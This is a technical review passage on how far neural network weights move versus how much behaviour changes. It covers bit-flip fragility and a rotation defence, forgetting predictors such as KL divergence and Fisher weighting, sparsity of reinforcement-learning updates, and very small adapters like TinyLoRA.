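*Rotated Robustness* offers an explanation for why a few bit flips in eight-bit weights are so destructive when most are harmless. A weight change affects the output in proportion to the activation that the weight multiplies. In the layer of OPT-125M that the paper examines, one activation had a size of about 6, while those around it mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. The same flip therefore changes the output at least 30 times as much if the weight multiplies the large activation rather than one of these small ones.

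The researchers traced three single-bit failures, one each in OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In every case, the flipped weight multiplied an activation whose peak size was in the top 0.3% for its layer, and in the two larger models it was the largest. Three cases are too few to show that all fatal flips work this way, but they fit the earlier evidence on super weights and massive activations.

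The proposed defence spreads each large activation over many positions. It multiplies the activations X by a matrix Q that rotates or reflects them without changing their length, and multiplies the weights W by the transpose of Q to compensate:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The basic operation turns two activations (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), so (6, 0) becomes about (4.24, 4.24). Repeating it across 512 positions spreads out an activation of 6 so that it contributes only about 0.27 to each position. The layer computes the same function as before, except for rounding when the new weights are converted to eight-bit integers.

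Q preserves the Euclidean length of any weight change, so the original damaging displacement is just as long in the rotated model, but it now involves many weights instead of one. The researchers calculated that reproducing the three original failures would take 1,906 bit flips in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B. These changes still greatly increased perplexity. The defence therefore prevents a single flip from moving the model far along the sharp direction, but doesn't make that direction any flatter.

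The best evidence that large activations cause the fragility comes from a control experiment. The defence mixes the largest activations most thoroughly, while the control did the same amount of mixing but assigned it to activations at random. After 100 chosen bit flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.31 with the normal defence and about 181,000 with the control. The normal defence also did better in all 11 other comparisons.

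Without a defence, eight language models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 chosen bit flips. With rotation as the defence, OPT-125M withstood 78 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B withstood 98. The other six did not exceed a perplexity of 100 in any of the 100 flips tested. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5-7B still scored close to normal on three sets of questions.

In the random-fault trials, none of the four protected models failed in 1,000 attempts. This is strong evidence that protection helps Qwen2.5-7B, which had failed 34 times without it. The evidence is much weaker for Llama-2-7B, which had failed once without protection, because a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have no failures in 1,000 trials about 37% of the time.

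The researchers measured the defence's overhead in four models. The defence increased storage by 0.1% to 0.6%, prompt processing time by 5% to 14%, and the time to generate each new token by 0.5% to 10%. It requires no retraining, but it covers only the large weight matrices, so a flip in a shared scale, a word embedding or a normalisation weight could still do serious damage.

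## Studies that compare weight distance with change in behaviour

Networks normally change through training, not by having a weight zeroed or a bit flipped. To find out whether weight distance tracks changes in behaviour during training, researchers have to measure both in the same networks. The few studies that have done so disagree about how closely the two are related, largely because they compare different kinds of networks and training runs.

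### Within one training run

In an early direct comparison from 2018, Benjamin and colleagues trained an image classifier with four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones on CIFAR-10. As it learned, they recorded how far its weights moved and how much its output probabilities changed. They measured both changes from one update to the next, from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next, and from the start of training.

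Early in training, a weight change of a given length usually came with a large change in the network's function. The ratio of function change to weight change fell as training continued and levelled off at around epoch 60, when test error stopped improving. Both the weights and the outputs kept changing after that.

For most of the run, the function tended to change less in epochs when the weights moved further. Between individual updates, weight distance and function distance were positively correlated late in training, but the correlation was weaker at the start, when the network was learning fastest. Distance from the initial weights had the clearest positive relationship with function distance, although this relationship also changed during the run.

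Part of that clean relationship is expected, because both distances start at zero and tend to grow. The same run can even give correlations of opposite sign, depending on whether distances are measured between successive epochs or from the start of training. Suppose the weights move 1, 2, 3 and 4 units in four successive epochs, always in the same direction, while the function moves 10, 5, 2 and 1 units. The correlation between these per-epoch distances is −0.96. Measured from the start, the weight distances are 1, 3, 6 and 10 and the function distances are 10, 15, 17 and 18, which gives a correlation of +0.88.

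Training settings also affected the ratio. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard size, and without it the weights moved further for the same change in the function. The change in the function from one epoch to the next shrank over training with weight decay and grew without it. In another experiment, on handwritten digits, Benjamin and colleagues penalised every training step for changing the network's outputs. The function eventually settled, but the weights kept drifting.

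### Between separately trained networks

Benjamin and colleagues also trained one network design from three random starts on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks' weights began far apart and moved further apart, but the functions they computed began almost identical and changed in nearly the same way until late in training, when they diverged. All three networks fitted the training images perfectly and classified about 50% of new images correctly. The distance between their weights was therefore a poor measure of how differently they behaved.

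Schürholt (2024), in *Hyper-Representations*, tested the relationship in larger collections of image classifiers. Within each collection, the networks differed only in their random seed. For every pair of networks, Schürholt measured how similar their weights were and, as the measure of behaviour, how similar their internal activations were on the same images.

Before comparing the weights, Schürholt aligned some of the networks by reordering the hidden units of one network to match those of another as closely as possible. Suppose the two hidden units in one network have incoming weights of 3 and −1, the two in another network have −1 and 3, and all the outgoing weights are equal. Compared entry by entry, the networks are √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, apart. Swapping the two units in one network reduces the distance to zero without changing that network's output.

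Among aligned networks, the correlation between weight similarity and behavioural similarity ranged from 0.1 to 0.78 in absolute value. It was weaker for larger networks and harder tasks. When Schürholt added copies of the networks with their hidden units in random order, the correlation fell to nearly zero, as expected, because reordering hidden units changes a network's weights but not its behaviour. Adding noise to the weights also weakened the correlation, but more gradually.

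These figures may understate the relationship for aligned networks. The networks within each collection had similar accuracy, so their behaviour differed little. Schürholt also converted each distance d into a similarity of e^(−d²), which is about 10⁻¹¹ at a distance of 5 and 10⁻¹⁶ at a distance of 6. If most pairs were that far apart, a few unusually close pairs would largely determine an ordinary linear correlation.

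Unaligned weights still contain information about a network's behaviour. In another test, Schürholt predicted each network's accuracy from its weights and scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in accuracy that they explain. A perfect score is 1, and a negative score means the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. With individual weights as inputs, R² exceeded 0.9 for the easier collections when the networks were aligned, but was often far below zero when they weren't. Summary statistics for each layer, which don't depend on the order of the units, gave an R² of at least 0.96 even after shuffling.

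### Predicting what a small network forgets

Fine-tuned networks start from the same weights, so they avoid most of the alignment problem. Shenfeld and colleagues studied which measure of change best predicts forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a network learns a new task. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 chat model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning.

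Testing many possible predictors on language models would have taken a lot of compute, so they built a much smaller version of the problem. They trained a three-layer perceptron, with about 536,000 weights, on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

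The fine-tuning methods included reinforcement learning and supervised training with different choices of correct label. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, while another labelled even digits either 0 or 4 and odd digits either 1 or 5. Each method produced about 500 results, from 15 learning rates, two schedules and checkpoints saved partway through training.

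The table shows how well each measure predicted forgetting across these results. Each R² comes from fitting a quadratic curve.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original model first (forward) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned model first (reverse) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output probabilities | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted weight change | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
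| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Euclidean distance between activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute differences between activations | 0.52 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes (L1) | 0.34 |

The spectral norm of a change in a weight matrix is the largest factor by which that change can stretch an input. The table doesn't include the Euclidean length of the weight change, the usual measure of how far the parameters moved.

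Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL divergence predicted forgetting best, even though they measured the divergence on images of digits and the forgetting on images of clothing. But measuring outputs instead of weights doesn't always predict forgetting better, since Euclidean distance between output probabilities did slightly worse than two of the weight measures.

One reason may be that Euclidean distance hardly changes once a network is confident. The original network had trained on randomly chosen labels of the right parity, so suppose it gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.2 when shown an even digit. Fine-tuning then raises label 0 to 0.96 and lowers the other four to 0.01 each. Between the original and fine-tuned outputs, the forward KL divergence is 2.1 and the Euclidean distance is 0.85. If further training raises label 0 to 0.9996 and lowers the others to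 0.0001 each, the KL divergence rises to 5.8 but the Euclidean distance only to 0.89. If the network also keeps forgetting, KL divergence can track the forgetting but Euclidean distance can't.

Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the KL divergence deliberately, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. They calculated which correct labelling of the digits was closest in KL divergence to the original network's predictions. Supervised training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that reinforcement learning forgets less because it tends to find solutions with a low KL divergence.

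The low scores for weight change don't rule out a close relationship between weight change and forgetting within each training method. Suppose one method causes three times as much forgetting per unit of distance as another, and both produce the same even spread of distances. Distance would predict forgetting perfectly within either method, but the R² for the combined results would be only 0.5. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a similar pattern for changes in activations, which were related to forgetting by different curves for different training objectives.

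### What Fisher weighting corrects

Fisher weighting should correct the main weakness of raw distance, which is that it treats sharp and flat directions alike. The usual version replaces the sum of Δᵢ² over all weights with

F₁Δ₁² + F₂Δ₂² + … + FₙΔₙ²

where Fᵢ measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to weight i. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the Fisher matrix on inputs from the old task, the one the network might forget. Even so, the weighted measure predicted forgetting no better than the spectral norm, which uses no data at all.

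The formula above uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so it leaves out how weight changes combine. Suppose the output is w₁ + w₂, and each weight has a Fisher value of 1. Raising w₁ by 1 and lowering w₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 1 changes it by 2. The diagonal formula gives 2 for both moves, but the full matrix gives 0 for the first and 4 for the second. If Shenfeld and colleagues used the diagonal version, this could partly explain why it performed poorly.

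Even the full Fisher matrix is accurate only for small changes. If a network choosing between two answers gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, the Fisher value for that answer's raw score is only about 0.01. Lowering the score by 4.6 reduces the probability to 0.5. The second-order estimate of the resulting KL divergence is 0.10, but the true value is 0.64. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a study of language models that update their own weights, reports that a second-order Fisher prediction and the measured change differed by a factor of 196 to 383. It notes that the prediction assumes the starting weights are at a minimum of the test loss, which they were not.

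Benjamin and colleagues compared penalties on weight changes with penalties on output changes as ways to prevent forgetting. They trained a perceptron on eight versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels in a different order. Penalising changes in the network's outputs for 1,024 stored examples preserved the first task better than penalising weight distance scaled by the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. A third method, which penalises changes to each weight according to how much that weight contributed to reducing the loss, did better than both. A weight-based measure can therefore work well if it identifies the important weights.

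### Results from language models

Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicted forgetting in their language models with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy. The table ranks predictors only for the small perceptron, so it doesn't show how much better KL divergence would predict forgetting in a language model than weight distance would.

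Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained two small chat models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, separately on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. They trained each model on each task in three ways: reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, and supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers. Across the 18 results, the correlation between forward KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Its square, 0.27, is the figure to compare with an R² of 0.71.

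The overall correlation is weak in large part because it combines the three tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, KL divergence was between about 800 and 1,250 for the arithmetic puzzles but no higher than 61 for the other two tasks, while forgetting differed much less. Within each task, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both general knowledge and the puzzles. Each correlation is based on only six results and largely reflects the gap between reinforcement learning, which had low KL divergence and little forgetting, and supervised fine-tuning. Between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the one with the higher KL divergence caused less forgetting in four of six comparisons.

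KL divergence may therefore separate methods that forget a lot from those that forget little, but rank similar methods poorly. The mixed correlations in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* are another reason for caution. Some researchers still use KL divergence as a stand-in for forgetting. *GFT* (2026) does so for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights, although it also reports benchmark scores, which broadly agree with the KL results.

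*MixSD* (2026) tested weight distance itself on larger models. The study used several training methods to teach three Qwen3 models invented facts and arithmetic rules. In one experiment, ordinary supervised fine-tuning cut the smallest model's average score on five unrelated benchmarks from 56.5% to 14.3%. When the training answers were closer to what the model would have written itself, its average after training was up to 40.3%.

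The researchers then compared forgetting with the length of the weight change and with a Fisher-based measure of how far the change lay along directions that strongly affect the model's outputs. They used about 40 checkpoints for each model.

| Model size | Correlation of forgetting with raw length | Correlation of forgetting with Fisher-based measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 0.34 | 0.56 |
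| 4 billion weights | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.10 | 0.57 |

Raw length predicted forgetting poorly in all three models. Forty checkpoints leave a lot of uncertainty, because even if all were independent, the correlation of 0.02 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.3. But the Fisher-based measure did better at every model size, as it had against the L1 measure in the small perceptron. Its squared correlations range from 0.31 to 0.67, so much of the forgetting remained unexplained.

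A much larger difference in weight distance can coincide with a clear difference in forgetting. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown puzzles, using either GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, or an evolution strategy. The evolution strategy scores 30 randomly perturbed copies of the model at each step and moves the weights towards the better ones. The two methods reached similar best scores, 56.4% for GRPO and 53.0% for the evolution strategy.

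After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning that wasn't part of the training, fell about 10% below its peak with the evolution strategy but stayed stable with GRPO. Abdi and colleagues attribute this forgetting to larger updates that affect more of the weights. They compared only two methods on one task outside the training, so they can't separate the effect of distance from other differences between the methods.

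The loss was also small given how far the weights moved. Each step of the evolution strategy combines 30 random directions in a space of 1.5 billion dimensions, so nearly all of the step's length is unrelated to the task. The weights probably moved mostly in directions that hardly affected the model.

### When distance is informative

Some researchers treat a smaller weight change as evidence of less forgetting. *RAFT* (2026) reports that its fine-tuning method changed SmolLM3-3B's weights by an average of 4.58%, compared with 5.24% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point. Given the weak correlations in *MixSD*, a 12.6% difference in distance between two training methods is poor evidence of less forgetting. *RAFT*'s benchmark results are much more useful.

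Two runs with the same number of training steps can also cover different distances. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that 24 steps on one repeated sentence moved the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples. If each step had length 1, 24 steps in the same direction would cover 24, while 24 in unrelated directions would cover about 4.9. The model retained more after training on varied examples, but the paper says that smaller weight changes may be part of the reason. It cites Shenfeld and colleagues for the claim that forgetting increases with the size of the move, although their strong result was for KL divergence, not weight distance.

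Distance is most informative for checkpoints from the same training run, measured from the same starting weights. Their hidden units usually still correspond, and if the data and settings stay the same, the mix of sharp and flat directions is less likely to change abruptly. In the evolution strategy run, old-task accuracy fell as the distance from the original weights grew. In the GRPO run, distance also grew but accuracy held steady, so the relationship from one method can't be applied to another. Estimating behaviour from distance therefore requires measuring both at several checkpoints of the same run, and checking again later because the ratio between them can change during training.

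## Small trained updates with large effects

Ordinary training can also change a model's behaviour a lot while moving its weights only a short distance. The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning. But much of the published evidence is about how many weights changed or how many parameters researchers trained, and neither determines how far the weights moved.

### How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

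In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training with seven methods. Across ten models, these methods left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the weight matrices. Four of the seven methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), are reinforcement learning only in a loose sense, because they learn from fixed collections of better and worse answers.

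The researchers then repeated two training runs, freezing every weight that hadn't changed the first time. One of these models scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% after full training. All its weights were within 0.0001 of those in the fully trained model, but this is a weak test of similarity. The learning rate was 0.0000005, and Adam moves a weight by about that much at each step, so a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move 0.0001. Many weights were probably within 0.0001 of their fully trained values before training began.

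The counts also depend on how large a difference must be to qualify as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, the share of changed weights in their sparsest model rises from 4% to 28%.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the unchanged weights to the bfloat16 format. When they repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, and rounding erases any change smaller than half that gap.

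In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of the weights in five models had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same from one step to the next. At their learning rate of 0.000003, a weight near 0.01 needs about ten steps in one direction before its stored value changes. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which these small steps accumulate. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared number formats and found that this sparsity in the updates was weak in 32-bit weights and strongest in an 8-bit format.

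Rounding can undo many of an update's weight changes without much altering its effect. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, repeated the published DPO training of OLMo-2-1B with a 32-bit copy of the weights. Rounding the result to bfloat16 returned 48% of the weights to their starting values, but changed the estimated sensitivity of the outputs to the update by only 3%. Training without the more precise copy can make the update itself smaller, because steps lost to rounding never accumulate. In a small Qwen model at two low learning rates, runs that kept the copy moved the weights 1.5 to 14 times as far as runs without it.

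In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that precision can't be the whole explanation. They counted the changed weights again with a test designed for bfloat16 and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Separate runs from the same model also tended to change the same weights. Of the weights in one matrix that changed in at least one of two runs, 58% changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance.

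Rounding could produce some of this overlap by itself. Bfloat16 represents small numbers more finely than large ones, so a step of a given size is more likely to change the stored value of a small weight. Runs from the same model start with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the overlap vanished when they rotated the weight matrices without changing the network's function. But rotation also changes which weights are small, so this result fits either explanation.

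The claim that reinforcement learning "barely touches" a model is wrong if it means that most weights take no part in training. The share of weights that changed can be almost anything, depending on how "changed" is defined. In a model with 14 billion weights, *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that reinforcement learning moved no weight by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix, so with that threshold, no weights count as changed.

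### Short moves in sensitive directions

The claim is more accurate when it refers to distance. Shiromani measured displacement as a fraction of the whole weight vector's length. The table also gives each update's leverage, which compares its effect with that of a random move of the same length. The effect is a second-order estimate of the KL divergence between the outputs before and after the move. A leverage of 1 means the update affects the outputs no more than a random move would.

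| Training stage | Relative displacement | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, long stretches of pre-training | 0.37–0.38 | 0.78–0.95 |
| Olmo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 0.15–0.16 | 5.4–5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.0006–0.0015 | 388–1,508 |
| OLMo-2-1B, DPO | 0.00085 | 1,452 |
| OLMo-2-1B, reinforcement learning after DPO | 0.00053 | 563 |

In a model with seven billion weights of typical size 0.02, a relative displacement of 0.001 has a Euclidean length of about 1.7. Random noise with a length of about 130 left Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score unchanged. Leverage accounts for part of the difference. The estimated KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a random move would have to be about 26 times as long as an update with a leverage of 700 to produce the same estimated divergence.

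An update with high leverage can still have a small total effect. The figures for Olmo-3-7B suggest that supervised fine-tuning changed the outputs nearly 200 times as much as reinforcement learning, measured by KL divergence. This estimate assumes that random moves have similar effects at both starting points and that the second-order approximation still holds over the longer move. The result fits the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning causes less KL divergence than supervised fine-tuning. KL divergence was their best predictor of forgetting.

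Part of the table's gap in leverage arises because supervised fine-tuning moved the weights much further than DPO did. In Shiromani's own runs on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, the leverage of supervised fine-tuning fell as the weights moved further from their starting values. At a relative displacement of 0.001, DPO's leverage was only two to four times that of supervised fine-tuning.

### Thirteen trained numbers

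Researchers can also restrict training to very few numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, designed an adapter called TinyLoRA that can train as little as one number. It replaces each adapted weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

Training changes only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition of W, which splits the matrix into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength. In the main experiments, the adapter keeps the two strongest pairs. Each P is a fixed, random 2 × 2 matrix.

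Vᵀ extracts an input's components along the two input directions. The trained combination of random matrices mixes these two components, Σ multiplies them by the strengths, and U converts the result back into a full-sized output. One trained number can therefore change nearly every entry of a matrix with millions of weights.

Matrices can also share trained numbers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven adapted matrices in each, or 196 in total. Dividing these into groups of up to 16, with one number per group, gives 13 numbers. Each number affects each matrix in its group differently, because every matrix has its own strongest directions. Together, the 13 numbers change most of the model's 7.6 billion weights.

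Training only 13 numbers does not limit how far the weights can move. The columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length 1, so the change to a matrix has the same length as the 2 × 2 product of Σ and the combination of random matrices. Suppose the strengths in Σ are 10 and 5, and the only random matrix has rows (1, −1) and (2, 0). Setting the trained number to 0.001 moves the weights by 0.017, and setting it to 1 moves them by 17.3. Morris and colleagues report the number of trained values and their storage size, 26 bytes, but not how far the weights moved.

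Morris and colleagues report that training just 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning uses up its limited capacity on irrelevant details of the example answers, whereas reinforcement learning only has to make correct answers more likely. The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the supervised runs used answers that the model hadn't written. The researchers acknowledge that training on the model's own answers might give different results.

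Reinforcement learning worked with the TinyLoRA adapter, which allows updates only in a matrix's strongest directions. This is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning tends to avoid those directions, and that forcing updates into them often destabilised training. Training only a few numbers doesn't guarantee success, though, since training only the largest weights ruined two OLMo models.

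### How much did the 13 numbers improve the model?

The same paper's results table gives the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a GSM8K score of 88.2%, not 76%. In that table, training 13 numbers raises the score to 91.8%, an improvement of 3.6 percentage points instead of 15, and training all the weights raises it to 91.7%. Measured from 76%, the 13-number update removes about 60% of the model's errors, but measured from 88.2% it removes only about 30%. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 numbers scores 83%, which is better than the 76% baseline but worse than the 88.2% one.

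Both baselines are uncertain. Morris and colleagues took the table's untrained and fully trained scores from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained base models, so the 88.2% may belong to the base model and not the chat model. The mathematics scores also suggest this. The table gives the untrained model 64.6% on MATH-500, while the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chat model 75.5% on MATH, the larger set from which those problems come. The other baseline is 76%, but Chen and colleagues measured 84% on GSM8K for the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B in their noise experiments. The table also lists exactly 76.0% for the smaller 3-billion-weight model, which may be a coincidence.

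The harder benchmarks have the same problem. The average score across six tests rises from 40.3% without training to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and 55.2% with full training. If 40.3% is the base model's score, some of the rise comes from the earlier fine-tuning that turned it into a chat model.

Differences in prompts and answer format could explain much of the disagreement about the baseline. The reward in these experiments required an exact match, so a correct number in the wrong format could be marked wrong. A small update that teaches the model the expected format would then look like a large gain in mathematical ability. Gan and Isola separated better formatting from newly solved problems in their noisy copies. The 13-number result needs a similar breakdown, with the same prompt and checker before and after training.

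Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, which could explain the difference.

### A rank-one adapter on a larger model

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-one adapter, the smallest ordinary kind of low-rank adapter, on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In a rank-one adapter, the two thin matrices are a single column and a single row. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, training these 10,000 numbers changes 25 million weights. Ward and colleagues adapted seven matrices in every layer by training just under 10 million numbers, less than 0.03% of the model's total.

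They used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 problems with worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and compared the adapter with training all the weights.

| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

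The often-quoted range of 73% to 90% is the share of full fine-tuning's improvement, not of its final score. The 73% figure is also imprecise because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the scores behind it correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers.

Supervised fine-tuning worked well here but poorly with 13 trained parameters. These results are compatible, because Morris and colleagues found that it worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

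### Numbers trained, weights altered and distance moved

The updates in these experiments are small in different ways, so the table lists the three quantities separately. Displacement is again given as a fraction of the weight vector's length.

| Update | Numbers trained | Weights altered | Relative displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on OLMo-2-1B (Shiromani) | All | 52% after rounding to bfloat16 | 0.00085 |
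| Reinforcement learning on a 14B model (*What Broke & Why*) | All | None by more than 1% of the standard deviation | About 0.001 |
| 13-number adapter (Morris and colleagues) | 13 | Nearly all in the adapted matrices | Not reported |
| Rank-one adapter (Ward and colleagues) | Just under 10 million | Nearly all in the adapted matrices | Not reported |

The entries for the two adapters describe the exact updates, but adding either update to bfloat16 weights could round some of the changes away. *What Broke & Why* prints the displacement for the 14B model as 0.00101%, though the percent sign seems to be a mistake. The paper gives the figure for the perceptron weights, which make up much of the model, as 0.001063 without a percent sign, and Shiromani's measurements also suggest a mistake.

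With the same correction, *What Broke & Why* gives a relative displacement of about 0.00015 for a low-rank adapter on a 32B model. The full training run on the 14B model moved the weights about seven times as far. But it also ran for 200 steps instead of 100 and used a different model, so the difference can't be attributed to the adapter alone.

### New abilities or existing ones?

A small update might add an ability or bring out one the model already had. Morris and colleagues suggest that, for GSM8K, the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

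The size of their update supports this, because thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold at most 208 bits, far too few to store much new knowledge of arithmetic. Nearly everything the trained model uses to solve a problem must therefore come from its original weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same adapter because updates that can be compressed this much allow tighter guarantees about performance on new problems.

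Comparisons of individual tokens also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly selects among tokens that were already likely under the base model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined positions where a base model and its trained version gave clearly different probabilities. At these positions, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time with one training method and more than 90% with another. In another test, the base model wrote solutions to AIME 2024 problems, with about 4% of the tokens replaced by the trained model's choices. This raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, roughly the trained model's own score.

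However, plausible tokens don't guarantee that the base model could have produced the whole solution. If a solution depends on 20 choices and the base model makes each one correctly with probability 0.3, it will succeed about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.95, the model will succeed 36% of the time. For practical purposes, the ability to solve the problem is new, even though every correct choice was already plausible.

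One way to distinguish these cases is to give the untrained model many attempts, with clear instructions about format and length. Dufour and colleagues used majority voting to show that the unmodified OLMo model could already solve most Countdown puzzles. The same test on the original Qwen models would show how many of the problems they solved after training they could already solve before it.

The rank-one adapter is large enough to hold a good deal of new information, so the argument from storage size doesn't apply to it. Its almost 10 million numbers take up about 19 megabytes at 16 bits each, and the solutions used to train it came from another model, which could have supplied new information. Ward and colleagues found that parts of the adapter responded to words such as "Wait" and to mathematical symbols, which is consistent with a change in how the model works through problems. But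 their attempts to steer the model using individual parts of the adapter were inconclusive, so it's unclear whether the adapter taught the model something new.
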